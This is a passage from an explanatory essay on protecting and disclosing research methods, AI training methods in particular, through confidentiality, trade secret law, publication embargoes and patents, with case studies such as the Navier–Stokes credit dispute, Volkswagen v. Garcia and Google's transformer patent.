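
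Technology companies sometimes ask for a further exception, called a residuals clause, which lets their staff use whatever they remember without consulting the documents. This may be tolerable for a list of customers, which is hard to memorise, but it would leave a training method with little protection if its main idea fits in one sentence that staff can easily remember.

Research sponsors also use confidentiality terms. Universities generally insist on their right to publish, but they may give a company one to three months to read a draft, remove its confidential data or apply for a patent. A veto over publication is a much greater restriction, and agreeing to one can also bring the research under export controls.

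### Why publication frees the recipient

Once the group publishes the method, it is no longer confidential, and the permitted-purpose clause no longer applies to it. The colleague may then use the published method as freely as anyone else. Without this exception, a colleague who helped the group early would be worse off than people who only read the paper. The agreement still covers details the group left out of the paper, such as settings or failed experiments.

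The group could try to leave out the exception for public information, though few colleagues would sign such an agreement. There is some precedent in *Warner-Lambert v. John J. Reynolds* (1959), where a federal court in New York held that the maker of Listerine had to keep paying royalties on the mouthwash's formula even though the formula had become public. But that case was about paying for a formula, and a court might be less willing to stop one scientist from using a method that every other scientist can use.

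Publication does not excuse an earlier breach of confidence. The Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, allows a court to extend an injunction after a secret becomes public, for long enough to remove the advantage gained by misusing it. If a colleague had secretly given an unpublished method to a company six months before publication, a court might bar the company from using it for about six months afterwards.

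### Reverse engineering and independent discovery

Trade secret law can reach outsiders who never signed an agreement, but it protects the holder only against improper ways of learning the secret.

The US Supreme Court explained this limit in *Kewanee v. Bicron* (1974). Harshaw, a division of Kewanee, made synthetic crystals for detecting radiation. After 17 years and more than $1 million of research, it grew a crystal 17 inches across, which nobody else had done. Several employees who had signed confidentiality agreements left and formed or joined a rival, Bicron, which grew a 17-inch crystal within nine months of its founding. Bicron argued that federal patent law displaced Ohio's trade secret law. The Court disagreed, partly because trade secret law gives much weaker protection than a patent. It does not stop anyone from discovering the secret independently or by reverse engineering a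 finished product.

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act (2016) has the same limit. Once a company releases a model, its rivals can therefore lawfully study it, unless they have promised not to. Many companies ask for that promise. ChatGPT's terms, for example, forbid a wide range of reverse-engineering methods, as *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) notes. Such terms have the usual weaknesses of a contract, and they cannot turn public knowledge into a secret. According to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), most companies simply assert trade secrecy, even over information that may not qualify.

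### Departing employees

Trade secret law does not cover an employee's general knowledge, skill and experience. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that confidentiality agreements therefore do little to stop expertise and general insights from spreading as AI researchers move between companies. Researchers are not allowed to take training code to a new employer, but they may arrive knowing which approaches are worth trying. The line between general knowledge and trade secrets is hard to draw in machine learning, where a valuable secret may be that a simple technique works at large scale.

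In many places an employer can use a non-compete clause to bar someone from working for a rival for a period after leaving. California, home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, voids almost all of these clauses, and since 2024 it has done so regardless of where the employee signed them. Employers cannot easily get around the ban by defining confidential information too broadly. In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), a California appeals court held that confidentiality terms were void because they would have permanently kept a former employee out of securities trading.

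A recent case shows how hard it is to hold the new employer responsible. Elon Musk's company xAI accused OpenAI of obtaining trade secrets through former xAI employees, including the engineer Xuechen Li. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit on 15 June 2026. She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to misappropriate secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026). Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that xAI's rewritten complaint still gave no plausible account of OpenAI knowingly obtaining or using confidential information. The dismissal was with prejudice, so xAI cannot file the same claim again (Chen, 2026, *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out*).

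The ruling leaves open the possibility that Li took something, but it means that a company needs evidence of what its rival knew and did, which is hard to get from outside. A university group that suspected a company of using its leaked method would have the same difficulty, with a smaller legal budget.

### Whistleblowers

Confidentiality can also hide dangers from the public, so the law limits it. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It does not protect someone who reveals a secret to a newspaper, or who reports a dangerous practice that breaks no law.

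The second gap matters for AI, where many risky practices are legal. California partly closed it with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025). The Act bars developers of the most powerful models from using contracts to stop employees who work on safety risks from telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive (2016) is broader in one way, because it excuses someone who reveals misconduct or wrongdoing to protect the public interest, even if the conduct was legal.

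For the safety group, this means an NDA may stop the colleague from using the method but should not be written to stop them from warning a regulator about it.

### How long secrets last

The economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American firms for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), the first systematic study of the question. Rivals generally learned within 12 to 18 months that a firm had decided to develop something. They generally had detailed information within about a year on how a new product or process worked.

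A firm can know how a product works without being able to make it. Mansfield, in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, describes another study, of 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. Legal imitation took on average about 70% as long as the original development and cost about 65% as much. For one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as invention, often because the inventor had practical know-how that outsiders lacked. For two unpatented products, firms thought a patent would have made imitation quicker and cheaper, because it would have required them to disclose information they were keeping secret.

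Engineers share some secrets because they find it useful. *Cooperation Between Rivals* describes how engineers at competing steel mills traded know-how informally. An engineer who is stuck on a problem may gain more from a rival's advice than the employer loses when the engineer helps in return.

AI methods seem to spread faster than the technology in Mansfield's survey. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other companies produced reasoning models within months. Epoch AI suggests that rivals learn from a successful release that an approach is worth the investment, even if the developer never explains it. SemiAnalysis describes a cycle in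 which one laboratory jumps ahead and the others identify its main advances, reverse-engineer them and catch up.

Leads in AI capability have become short. The Decoder reports, using Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, that GPT-4 held first place for about a year, but since February 2024 the median time at the top has been about seven weeks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that the best models with downloadable weights are about four months behind the best closed ones, and six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities.

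These figures measure how quickly rivals match a model's performance, which is only a rough guide to how long its methods stay secret. A rival might use a different method, or distil the leading model without learning how its developer built it. The figures also include training time. According to Epoch AI, a company that learned a new technique on release day would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it.

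The value of AI companies' secrets is also debatable. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how much of each model's benchmark score came from computing power, from progress shared across the field, and from techniques particular to its developer. For the top-scoring models, computing power accounted for 80–90% of performance. Secret techniques mattered more for smaller models, where some developers used computing power up to 61 times as efficiently as others.

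If that pattern still holds, a company without enough chips could not catch up with the leading companies just by stealing a method, but someone with a modest budget could gain a lot from a stolen method. That is bad for a group worried about misuse by smaller actors. But the data end in March 2025, and the pattern may have changed since. The estimates also count high-quality data and good engineering as part of a company's secret techniques, so they do not separately measure the value of methods that a competitor could copy from a description.

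### The Navier–Stokes dispute

A dispute in September 2026 about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, raised the question of what protects an unpublished idea that its authors have not kept completely secret. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether the equations can "blow up", meaning that a smoothly moving fluid reaches infinite speed in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the answer.

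Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent most of a year on related problems. On 15 August they found a blowup under a smooth external force in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, but they did not publish it immediately. They had used several AI models, including OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and Buckmaster says they put all their drafts into Codex throughout the project.

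According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company's own effort began on 1 September, when staff heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Clay Institute's problems. OpenAI set a new internal model to work on all the institute's open problems. About 10,000 AI agents found a Navier–Stokes blowup, also with a smooth outside force, in about 88 hours. OpenAI announced the proof on 8 September, hours after Buckmaster and Alpöge rushed out their Euler result.

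Buckmaster found the resemblance suspicious. According to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*, he said that almost nobody else he knew of was using a smooth force, and that hearing the word "forced" was a bright red flag. He asked OpenAI employees whether the model had been trained on the pair's Codex sessions, and says he got no answer about training. He says that OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck twice asked to have Alpöge removed from authorship and, when Buckmaster threatened to go public, asked why he would ruin his career. But Buckmaster said he did not know whether OpenAI had used the pair's data and was not accusing anyone.

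OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before its release. It says it gave separate groups of agents every version of the problem, with and without an outside force, and that its agents first solved a version of the Euler problem that the pair had not solved. On 8 September it said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, although it thought this unlikely. In a statement the next evening, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem*, OpenAI said it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the preceding two months to have influenced the system.

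TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports Bubeck's different account of the conversations. He denied asking to remove Alpöge from Alpöge's own work. He said the two sides had discussed making Buckmaster lead author of a rewritten version of OpenAI's proof, and that he thought it inappropriate for a competitor's employee to be an author of that version. He apologised for the remark about Buckmaster's career and said he had retracted it immediately. No independent body has tested either account.

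Whichever account is right, the law gave the pair little protection. Copyright covered the wording of their drafts but not the mathematical ideas. They had no confidentiality agreement with OpenAI about the research, and their collaboration was informal. Whoever started the rumour may have broken somebody's trust, but a rumour that a problem has been solved reveals little or nothing about the method.

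A signed agreement might not have helped much either, because the general approach was already public. Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on a strategy developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and Buckmaster credits them with the basic idea. Buckmaster's team had a narrower secret, which was that the approach was working. That could in theory be a trade secret, but the team would have had to show that it had commercial value and that they had taken reasonable steps to protect it. Putting the drafts into a competitor's software might have counted against them, depending on the software's terms.

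Those terms were the closest thing the pair had to a confidentiality agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI says it does not train on business customers' data by default, and users of personal accounts can opt out (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*). Nobody has publicly established which terms covered Buckmaster's sessions. Researchers should therefore check their account's plan and settings before putting unpublished work into an AI tool, because they may not be able to find out later what happened to the data.

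Both sides agree that a rumour prompted OpenAI's effort. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, compares this to computer security, where a rumour of a flaw in a program can now be enough for people to set AI agents to find it. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that researchers may stop sharing promising directions with each other, which would do lasting damage to open science.

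The comparison is less worrying for the safety group. A famous mathematical problem has an exact statement, and a computer can check a proposed proof. A rumour that somebody has a better way to train safe models gives the agents a much vaguer target. But the group would be wise not to announce its results months before it is ready to explain them, because a capable company could start looking for the same method and would owe the group nothing if it succeeded.

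### Delays imposed by AI companies

Researchers' employment contracts usually make their work confidential until the employer approves a paper, so an employer can delay publication without negotiating. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. According to TNW's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists.

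According to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper deserved publication. One researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers now. The transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, is the neural network design behind most language models. DeepMind replied that it still published hundreds of papers a year.

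A six-month embargo is several times as long as the seven weeks for which a leading model typically stays ahead, so a paper may appear only after its method has stopped giving Google an advantage. The delay could also give a safety team time to prepare for a dangerous method, but the reported motive was commercial. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* says the company also held back work that showed its own models performing worse than others or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models, both of which outsiders would have had good reason to want.

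Google is not known to have published the policy, so it is unclear how many papers the policy has delayed or whether the six-month period still applies. The company was still withholding technical details at the end of 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI developers on what they disclose, quotes Google's reason for not reporting how much computing power it used. Google said the risk of revealing trade secrets and helping people reverse-engineer its models outweighed the benefit of giving exact numbers.

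### Embargoes on security flaws

Computer security researchers have the most experience with embargoes intended to prevent harm. Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the manufacturer privately and agrees to wait while it prepares a fix. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software and hardware, normally allows 90 days. The researcher then publishes whether or not the fix is ready, because without a deadline the manufacturer might never act.

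Many of these embargoes rely on trust, and those who break one are usually told about the next flaw later. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef, a researcher in Belgium, found a serious weakness in the encryption that protects Wi-Fi. The developers of the operating system OpenBSD objected to a long wait, so Vanhoef let them release a fix early without explaining it. He later called this a bad decision, because somebody could have studied the fix and worked out the flaw. He said OpenBSD would get shorter notice in future.

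The same problem ended the embargo on Spectre and Meltdown, two sets of flaws in most modern processors that let a program read data it should not have had access to, such as passwords. Project Zero reported them to the chipmakers Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. The companies planned to announce them on 9 January 2018, when the fixes would be ready. In the meantime, other research teams found the flaws independently and joined the embargo.

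But the developers of Linux, an open-source operating system, work in public, and outsiders noticed them hurrying to make a major change that would slow computers down. On 26 December an AMD engineer posted a message that more or less described Meltdown while explaining why AMD's chips did not need the change. Outside experts began to work out the flaw, and the technology site The Register published a story on 2 January. Google and the other companies disclosed everything the next day, six days early.

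The embargo still lasted seven months, long enough for the largest companies to prepare most of their fixes. It worked because relatively few organisations needed to know, they all wanted the flaws fixed, and everyone had agreed on an end date. An embargo on a training method would lack some of these advantages. A security flaw becomes less dangerous once users install a fix, but there may be no fix for a method that makes models more capable, so the delay would help only if somebody used the time to prepare defences.

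### Two courts asked to stop security papers

If researchers refuse to delay publication, a company can ask a court to block it. Dutch and English courts reached opposite results in two similar cases, and the computer scientist Flavio Garcia was one of the researchers in both.

The Dutch case concerned the MIFARE Classic, an NXP chip that millions of people carried in travel cards, including London's Oyster card. Researchers at Radboud University in Nijmegen worked out its secret encryption algorithm and showed how to break it. They told NXP in March 2008 and planned to publish in October. NXP asked a court in Arnhem to forbid publication, arguing that criminals would use the paper to copy cards.

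On 18 July 2008, the court refused to block publication. It gave great weight to freedom of expression and the public's interest in learning about serious flaws in a widely used chip. It also reasoned that any damage to NXP would result from selling a defective chip, not from the article describing the defects. The researchers had studied chips that anyone could obtain and had given NXP several months' warning.

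In 2013 Garcia, by then at the University of Birmingham, and two colleagues at Radboud planned to publish a paper on Megamos Crypto, the algorithm in many cars' electronic immobilisers, which stop the engine from starting without the right key. They had notified the chip's manufacturer about nine months before the planned publication. Volkswagen asked the High Court in London to stop them from publishing the algorithm, and on 25 June 2013 Mr Justice Birss granted a temporary injunction in *Volkswagen v. Garcia*.

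How the researchers got the algorithm made a large difference. They had extracted it from Tango Programmer, a program that locksmiths and others could buy online, rather than by taking a chip apart. The judge thought it likely that the program's makers had obtained the algorithm improperly, and that the researchers should have realised this. The researchers had promised Volkswagen nothing, but the law of confidence can also bind outsiders who know, or ought to know, that information came from a breach.

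The judge also weighed academic free speech against "the security of millions of Volkswagen cars". Volkswagen had offered to let the researchers publish without the algorithm, but they refused. That offer made the injunction look like a smaller restriction on speech, although other scientists would have found a paper without the algorithm much harder to check.

Neither decision followed a full trial, so they are weak precedents. Still, the difference between them suggests that a court is more likely to delay a paper if its authors relied on information that somebody may have taken improperly, and if publication would endanger people who cannot quickly protect themselves. Replacing the immobilisers in millions of cars, for example, takes far longer than updating software.

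The injunction delayed the paper by two years. After negotiations with Volkswagen, the researchers published it in August 2015 with a single sentence removed.

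## How a patent reaches a published method

Confidentiality ends when a paper appears, but a patent can restrict use of the method for years afterwards. It is the only private right that can be enforced against a stranger who read the paper, copied no code and promised nothing. It can also be enforced against people who never read the paper, because neither independent invention nor ignorance of the patent is a defence to infringement. Clean-room reimplementation can defeat a copyright claim, but it is no defence to patent infringement if the new code carries out a patented method.

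### From filing to grant

A patent application describes the invention and ends with numbered sentences called claims, which define what other people may not do without permission. Only the claims determine infringement, so a patent might cover just one of five new ideas in a paper.

In most of the world, the application has to come before the paper. The European Patent Office (EPO) counts anything public before the filing date against the applicant, including the applicant's own preprint or conference talk. The United States gives inventors a year to apply after their own disclosure. A group that posts a preprint before applying can therefore still seek a US patent, but has almost certainly lost the chance of a European one. Many inventors avoid this problem by filing a US provisional application before publishing, which is fairly cheap and holds their filing date for 12 months. By treaty,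 they can apply in other countries within those 12 months and keep the original date.

Google filed its first provisional patent application for the transformer on 23 May 2017, 20 days before its researchers released *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the design. It filed an international application on 23 May 2018, the last day allowed. One of the resulting US patents, *Attention-based sequence transduction neural networks* (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2020), issued in July 2020. The 20-year term runs from the full application, not the provisional one, so this patent should expire in May 2038 if Google keeps paying the fees.

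The owner generally cannot sue until the patent office grants the patent. In this case the grant came three years after the first filing, which is a long time in a field as fast-moving as AI.

The patent names the paper's eight authors as inventors, but Google owns it. University researchers usually have to assign their inventions to their employer too.

Patent offices normally publish applications 18 months after filing, and an application must describe the invention in enough detail for a skilled reader to carry it out. Unless a government orders secrecy, patenting a dangerous method therefore makes the instructions available to everyone, including people in countries where the inventor has no patent.

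### What one claim of the transformer patent covers

Claim 1 of Google's patent covers a computer system with a neural network that turns an input sequence into an output sequence, such as an English sentence into a German one. The network must have a decoder that produces the output one position at a time. The decoder must receive a representation of every input item and apply self-attention to the output positions it has already reached.

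Self-attention updates the network's representation of each word using the other words. For each word, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares one word's query with the keys of the words it can use, and gives more weight to the values of words whose keys match better. The paper gives the formula as softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns the matching scores into weights that add up to one. Claim 1 is broader than the formula because it requires the network to use queries, keys and values but does not specify how, so a competitor who left out the division by √d would still be within the claim.

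The claim covers any translation program built like the one in the paper, whatever its size, languages, training data or purpose, so a hospital and a weapons manufacturer would both need Google's permission to use one.

A system that lacks even one element of the claim falls outside its literal wording, although US courts sometimes extend a claim to a close equivalent. The claim's wording does not cover older translation systems that passed information from word to word without self-attention, or models such as Google's BERT, which analyse text but do not generate an output one position at a time. The paper also explains how the researchers trained their model, but none of the patent's 18 claims includes a training step.

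It is harder to tell whether Claim 1 covers chatbots. Cravath's *How ChatGPT Understands Context* (2024) explains that GPT models use only the decoder half of the original design. Claim 1 never mentions the other half, the encoder, but it does separate the input from the output. A GPT model processes the user's prompt and its own answer as one continuous sequence, so lawyers could argue about whether the prompt is an "input" as the claim uses the word. Google applied separately for a patent on decoder-only models and obtained it in January 2024 (Shazeer, Kaiser and colleagues, *Attention-based decoder-only sequence transduction neural networks*), so it did not have to rely on winning that argument.

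### Which machine-learning methods qualify in the United States

A new and useful method can still fail to qualify for a patent, because US courts do not allow patents on abstract ideas, including mathematics. Under *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), a court first asks whether a claim is directed to an abstract idea. If it is, the court asks whether the claim adds an inventive concept that amounts to significantly more than the idea.

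In April 2025 the Federal Circuit, the court that hears US patent appeals, applied this test to machine-learning patents for the first time, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp*. Recentive had patented ways of using machine learning to schedule live events and choose which programmes television stations would show in each area. The patents' description allowed "any suitable" machine-learning technique, according to Sheppard Mullin's *Not A Categorical Ban*. The court held the patents ineligible because they applied generic machine learning to a new kind of data without improving the machine learning itself. Retraining the model as new data arrived did not count as an improvement because machine learning ordinarily works that way.

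Recentive's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025) asked the Supreme Court to reverse the decision. It argued that the rule would exclude valuable applications, such as a smartwatch algorithm that detects seizures, and would push inventors towards trade secrets. The Court declined to hear the case in December 2025, as IPWatchdog reports in *SCOTUS Scraps Recentive's Petition Seeking Clarity on Eligibility for Machine Learning Claims* (2025).

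The US Patent and Trademark Office was meanwhile becoming more open to patents on such methods. DeepMind had applied to patent a training method that addresses catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to get worse at an old task while it learns a new one. The method estimates how important each weight was to the old task, then penalises changes to the important ones during further training. In the version DeepMind's researchers published in 2017, the penalty on a weight is proportional to its importance multiplied by the square of how far it has moved from its old value. The patent claim requires only a penalty "based on" importance, so it would cover other formulas too.

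The patent office's appeal board rejected the claim as obvious and, on its own initiative, also rejected it as ineligible because it was mathematics. In *Ex parte Desjardins*, Squires (2025), the office's director, writing for a three-member review panel, overturned the decision on eligibility. The panel accepted that the claim included a mathematical calculation, but found that the claim as a whole improved how the model worked, because the model could learn new tasks while keeping its old abilities. It also credited savings in storage, since one model could do the work of several. But the panel left the obviousness rejection in place, so DeepMind still did not get a patent.

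The USPTO made *Desjardins* binding on its examiners and judges in November 2025, according to its notice *PTAB designates as precedential an Appeals Review Panel decision* (2025). Kim (2025), in *Advance notice of change to the MPEP*, told examiners how to apply it. The application must describe a technical improvement in enough detail for a specialist to recognise it, and the claim must include the steps that produce that improvement. Merely asserting that the method works better is not enough. Bloomberg Government's *AI Patent Eligibility Has Shifted With One Machine-Learning Case* (2026) reports that the appeal board used similar reasoning in December 2025 to accept a modular machine-learning system in *Ex parte Carmody*.

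Courts don't have to follow the Patent Office, and in 2026 the Federal Circuit continued to reject machine-learning patents. In February it ruled against a company that had accused Amazon of infringing one (Mealey's, *Federal Circuit Finds Another AI Patent Directed At Abstract Concepts*). In July it decided *Dental Monitoring v. Align*, about software that assesses orthodontic treatment from patients' photographs of their teeth. Sterne Kessler's *Incident to the Very Nature of Machine Learning* explains that the patents let the user pick a well-known neural network from a list, which made it hard to argue that the network was inventive. The patents also required training the network on more than 1,000 labelled dental images, but the court considered training on relevant data conventional. The decision is not a binding precedent, but the Supreme Court has shown little interest in changing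 the Federal Circuit's approach, and in November it declined to hear two more challenges (Brachmann, *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit's Section 101 Analysis*, 2026).

The safety group's method looks much more like DeepMind's than like the dental software, because it changes how a model learns. An examiner would probably consider it eligible if the group claimed the specific steps that make models harder to misuse. The group would still have to show that the steps were new and not obvious, and a court might later disagree with the examiner.

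### The European position

The European Patent Convention bars patents on mathematical methods and computer programs "as such". An applicant can avoid that exclusion by claiming a computer that carries out the method. Inventive step, Europe's version of the test for obviousness, is harder to satisfy because the European Patent Office counts only features that help to solve a technical problem.

Under the EPO's guidelines, a neural network that identifies irregular heartbeats in a heart monitor serves a technical purpose, but one that only sorts documents by their textual content does not. If the purpose is technical, the steps for training the network can also count towards the invention's technical character. A general-purpose training method may have no specific technical purpose, which would make it harder to patent.

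In decision T 702/20 in 2022, an EPO appeal board rejected Mitsubishi Electric's application for a neural network with fewer connections than usual. Mitsubishi argued that the network saved storage and computation. The board replied that a network with fewer connections is a different network and may not learn the same things, so the savings did not establish a technical effect. The American panel in *Desjardins* was more receptive to an argument about storage, though DeepMind had also shown how its model kept its abilities. The safety group might do better in Europe if it presented its method as protecting a computer system against attack rather than as making a chatbot refuse certain requests.

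In February 2026 the UK Supreme Court moved closer to the EPO's approach when it decided *Emotional Perception*, a case about a neural network that recommends music. The court treated the network as a computer program but held that this alone did not exclude the invention from being patented. It sent the application back to the UK patent office for further examination.

### What the owner can win

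A company infringes a US method claim by carrying out every step in the United States without permission. The patent owner can then ask for damages and an injunction, which is a court order to stop.

Damages are easier to get for patent infringement than for breach of contract, because a patent owner who wins in a US court is entitled to at least a reasonable royalty, roughly what the infringer would have agreed to pay for a licence. A judge may triple the award if the infringement was deliberate.

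Injunctions are less certain. Until 2006, American courts granted them almost automatically to patent owners who won. In *eBay v. MercExchange*, the Supreme Court required owners to show that they had suffered irreparable harm, that money would not adequately compensate them, that the balance of hardships favoured an injunction, and that an injunction would not harm the public interest. The Court added that university researchers who prefer to license their inventions might still meet this test. If a patent owner fails the test, the infringer may be able to keep using the invention for a fee, even if the owner wants to stop a harmful use.

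A patent owner cannot get an injunction against the US government, or against a contractor using the invention for the government with its authorisation. The owner can only claim compensation.

### Why training methods are hard to protect

Infringement of a patent on a training method can be hard to detect, because training takes place on a company's own computers and the finished weights may not reveal how the company produced them. The owner of a patent on a pump, by comparison, can buy a rival's pump and take it apart. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg raised this problem of detection after *Desjardins*. American courts can order a defendant to hand over internal documents, but the patent owner first needs enough evidence to file a plausible complaint. A claim on a model's structure is easier to enforce, at least against open models, because anyone who downloads the weights can usually see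 the structure.

Competitors can also design around a claim. DeepMind's claim requires a penalty based on the importance of each weight. A developer could reduce forgetting without this penalty by mixing examples of the old task into the new training data. A broader claim would be harder to avoid but also more likely to cover something other researchers had already published.

A company accused of infringement will usually challenge the patent itself, either in court or through a review at the Patent Office. An office policy makes these reviews harder to obtain against older patents, and the Supreme Court left that policy in place in October 2026 when it declined to hear Google's appeal (The News International, *Supreme Court rejects Google challenge to patent office review policy*). The policy would do little to protect a recent patent on a new training method.

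Patent coverage also has geographic gaps. Google sought transformer patents in several places. The Canadian Intellectual Property Office issued one in October 2023, and its first claim covers self-attention over the input. The European Patent Office's *Attention-Based Sequence Transduction Neural Networks* (2023) is a published application, which is not itself a granted patent. Few universities would pay to file and maintain patents in every country with a capable AI company.

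A company could train its model in a country where the method isn't patented and bring the weights to the United States. American law forbids importing a product made by a patented process, but in *Bayer v. Housey* (2003) the Federal Circuit held that this rule covers only physical goods, not information. Weights are numbers, so a court might well treat them as information. A patent claim on running the model, like Google's, would still apply when the company used the model in the United States, but a claim only on the training method might not.

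### Research exemptions

Many academics assume that they can use patented methods freely because their work is not commercial. In the United States they are mostly wrong.

The leading case is *Madey v. Duke University* (2002). The physicist John Madey ran a laser laboratory at Duke and owned patents on some of its equipment. He resigned after Duke removed him as director, and sued when the university kept using the equipment. The Federal Circuit held that the exemption for experiments covers only amusement, idle curiosity or "strictly philosophical inquiry". It does not cover work that furthers an institution's legitimate business, which for a university includes teaching students and winning grants. State universities have some separate protection, because the US Constitution shields states from most patent damages claims.

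European exemptions are wider but depend on what the researcher is studying. The Agreement on a Unified Patent Court, in force in 18 EU countries, permits experiments "relating to the subject-matter of the patented invention". A European university could test whether the safety group's training method works and try to improve it. It would probably need permission to use the method as a tool in unrelated research, such as training a model to study proteins. German courts have applied a similar rule to commercial drug trials, so the researcher does not have to be an academic.

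Under the European rule, a group that patents a method to prevent misuse might be unable to stop an AI company from experimenting on it to learn how it increases capability, as long as the company did not go on to use the method in a product. The same experiment would infringe the patent under American law, but the group could act only if it found out.

### Whether patents deter researchers

Most academics don't check whether a method is patented. John Walsh, Charlene Cho and Wesley Cohen surveyed 414 biomedical researchers at universities, government laboratories and non-profit institutes for *View from the Bench* (2005). Only 5% regularly looked for patents that might affect their research. About 1% reported that a patent had delayed a project by more than a month, and none reported abandoning a project because of one. By contrast, other scientists had refused 19% of their most recent requests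 for research materials. Control over physical samples therefore affected these researchers much more than patents did. The survey relied on memory and could not count projects that researchers never considered because someone else held patents in the field.

In *Do Formal Intellectual Property Rights Hinder the Free Flow of Scientific Knowledge?* (2007), Fiona Murray and Scott Stern looked for subtler effects. They found 169 papers in *Nature Biotechnology* whose discoveries also became the subject of US patents. A patent usually issues years after the paper, so Murray and Stern could compare how often other scientists cited each paper before and after the grant, using similar unpatented papers as a baseline. Citations fell by roughly 10–20% after the grant. This suggests some researchers moved away from patented work, although a scientist worried about a lawsuit might use a method without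 citing it.

Heidi Williams found in an earlier study that Celera's contracts had reduced genetic research. She and Bhaven Sampat found no comparable effect from gene patents in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019), which examined about 1,500 US patent applications that claimed human genes. Genes in successful applications attracted about as much later research as genes in unsuccessful ones. Sampat and Williams also compared applications that went to more and less lenient examiners. Which examiner an application gets is largely a matter of luck, so this comparison is close to an experiment. They again found no important effect on scientific papers, drug trials or diagnostic tests.

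Disclosure may explain the difference from Celera. A patent applicant, unlike Celera, had to publish the sequence. Scientists could then use it and risk a lawsuit, knowing that patent owners seldom sue universities.

Results from genetics may not carry over to computing. In *Patents and Cumulative Innovation* (2015), Alberto Galasso and Mark Schankerman studied what happened after the Federal Circuit invalidated a patent, again relying on chance, this time in how judges were assigned to cases. Later patents cited the invention about 50% more often after it became free to use. The effect appeared in computing, electronics and medical instruments but not in drugs or chemicals, and came mostly from small firms building on large firms' patents.

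A patent on the safety group's method would probably do little to stop an academic from using it to build more capable models, because the academic would be unlikely to look for the patent or be sued. The patent is more likely to influence a company with a legal department and a product to protect, provided the company cannot hide its use of the method or get the same result another way.

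## Patents held to block harmful uses or to keep methods free

Some inventors patent a method to keep it available to everyone or to forbid uses they consider wrong, rather than to earn royalties. People call both kinds of patent "defensive", but the two aims can conflict. If the safety group kept its training method open to every university and hospital, a company that wanted to build more capable models could use it too.

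### Keeping a method open

An inventor who only wants to keep a method free usually doesn't need a patent, because publishing the method should stop anyone else from patenting it. Lawyers call this defensive publication, and IBM ran a technical bulletin for the purpose for about forty years. Publishing costs very little, but it has no effect on a patent that somebody applied for earlier, and competitors can still patent improvements.

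A defensive patent works as a threat. If a competitor sues, the owner can sue back, so both sides have a reason not to sue. The threat doesn't work against companies that make their money from patent lawsuits, because they have no products that could infringe.

Owners can also pool their patents. Members of the Open Invention Network, founded in 2005, let each other use their patents on the Linux operating system free of charge. A pool needs the important owners to join, and they may not want to. For example, the main American patents on the gene-editing technique CRISPR are divided between the University of California and the Broad Institute, a non-profit research centre linked to Harvard and MIT. According to the Broad Institute's *Statements and background on the CRISPR patent process*, a company might need licences from both, and the Broad has repeatedly asked the university to discuss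 a pool.

A pledge is simpler, since the owner only announces that it will not sue. *The Substance of OpenAI's Patent Pledge* (Crouch, 2024) gives the example of IBM, which in 2005 irrevocably promised not to assert 500 specific patents against open-source software. Tesla's 2014 promise was much vaguer and covered anyone who used its technology "in good faith".

### OpenAI's pledge and its exceptions

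OpenAI made its own patent pledge on 11 October 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Patent Pledge Hints at Broader Infringement Suit Strategy* (2024). In *Our approach to patents* (2025), the company promises to "only use our patents defensively". The promise does not cover anyone who threatens or brings a claim against OpenAI, helps somebody else to do so, or engages "in activities that harm us or our users".

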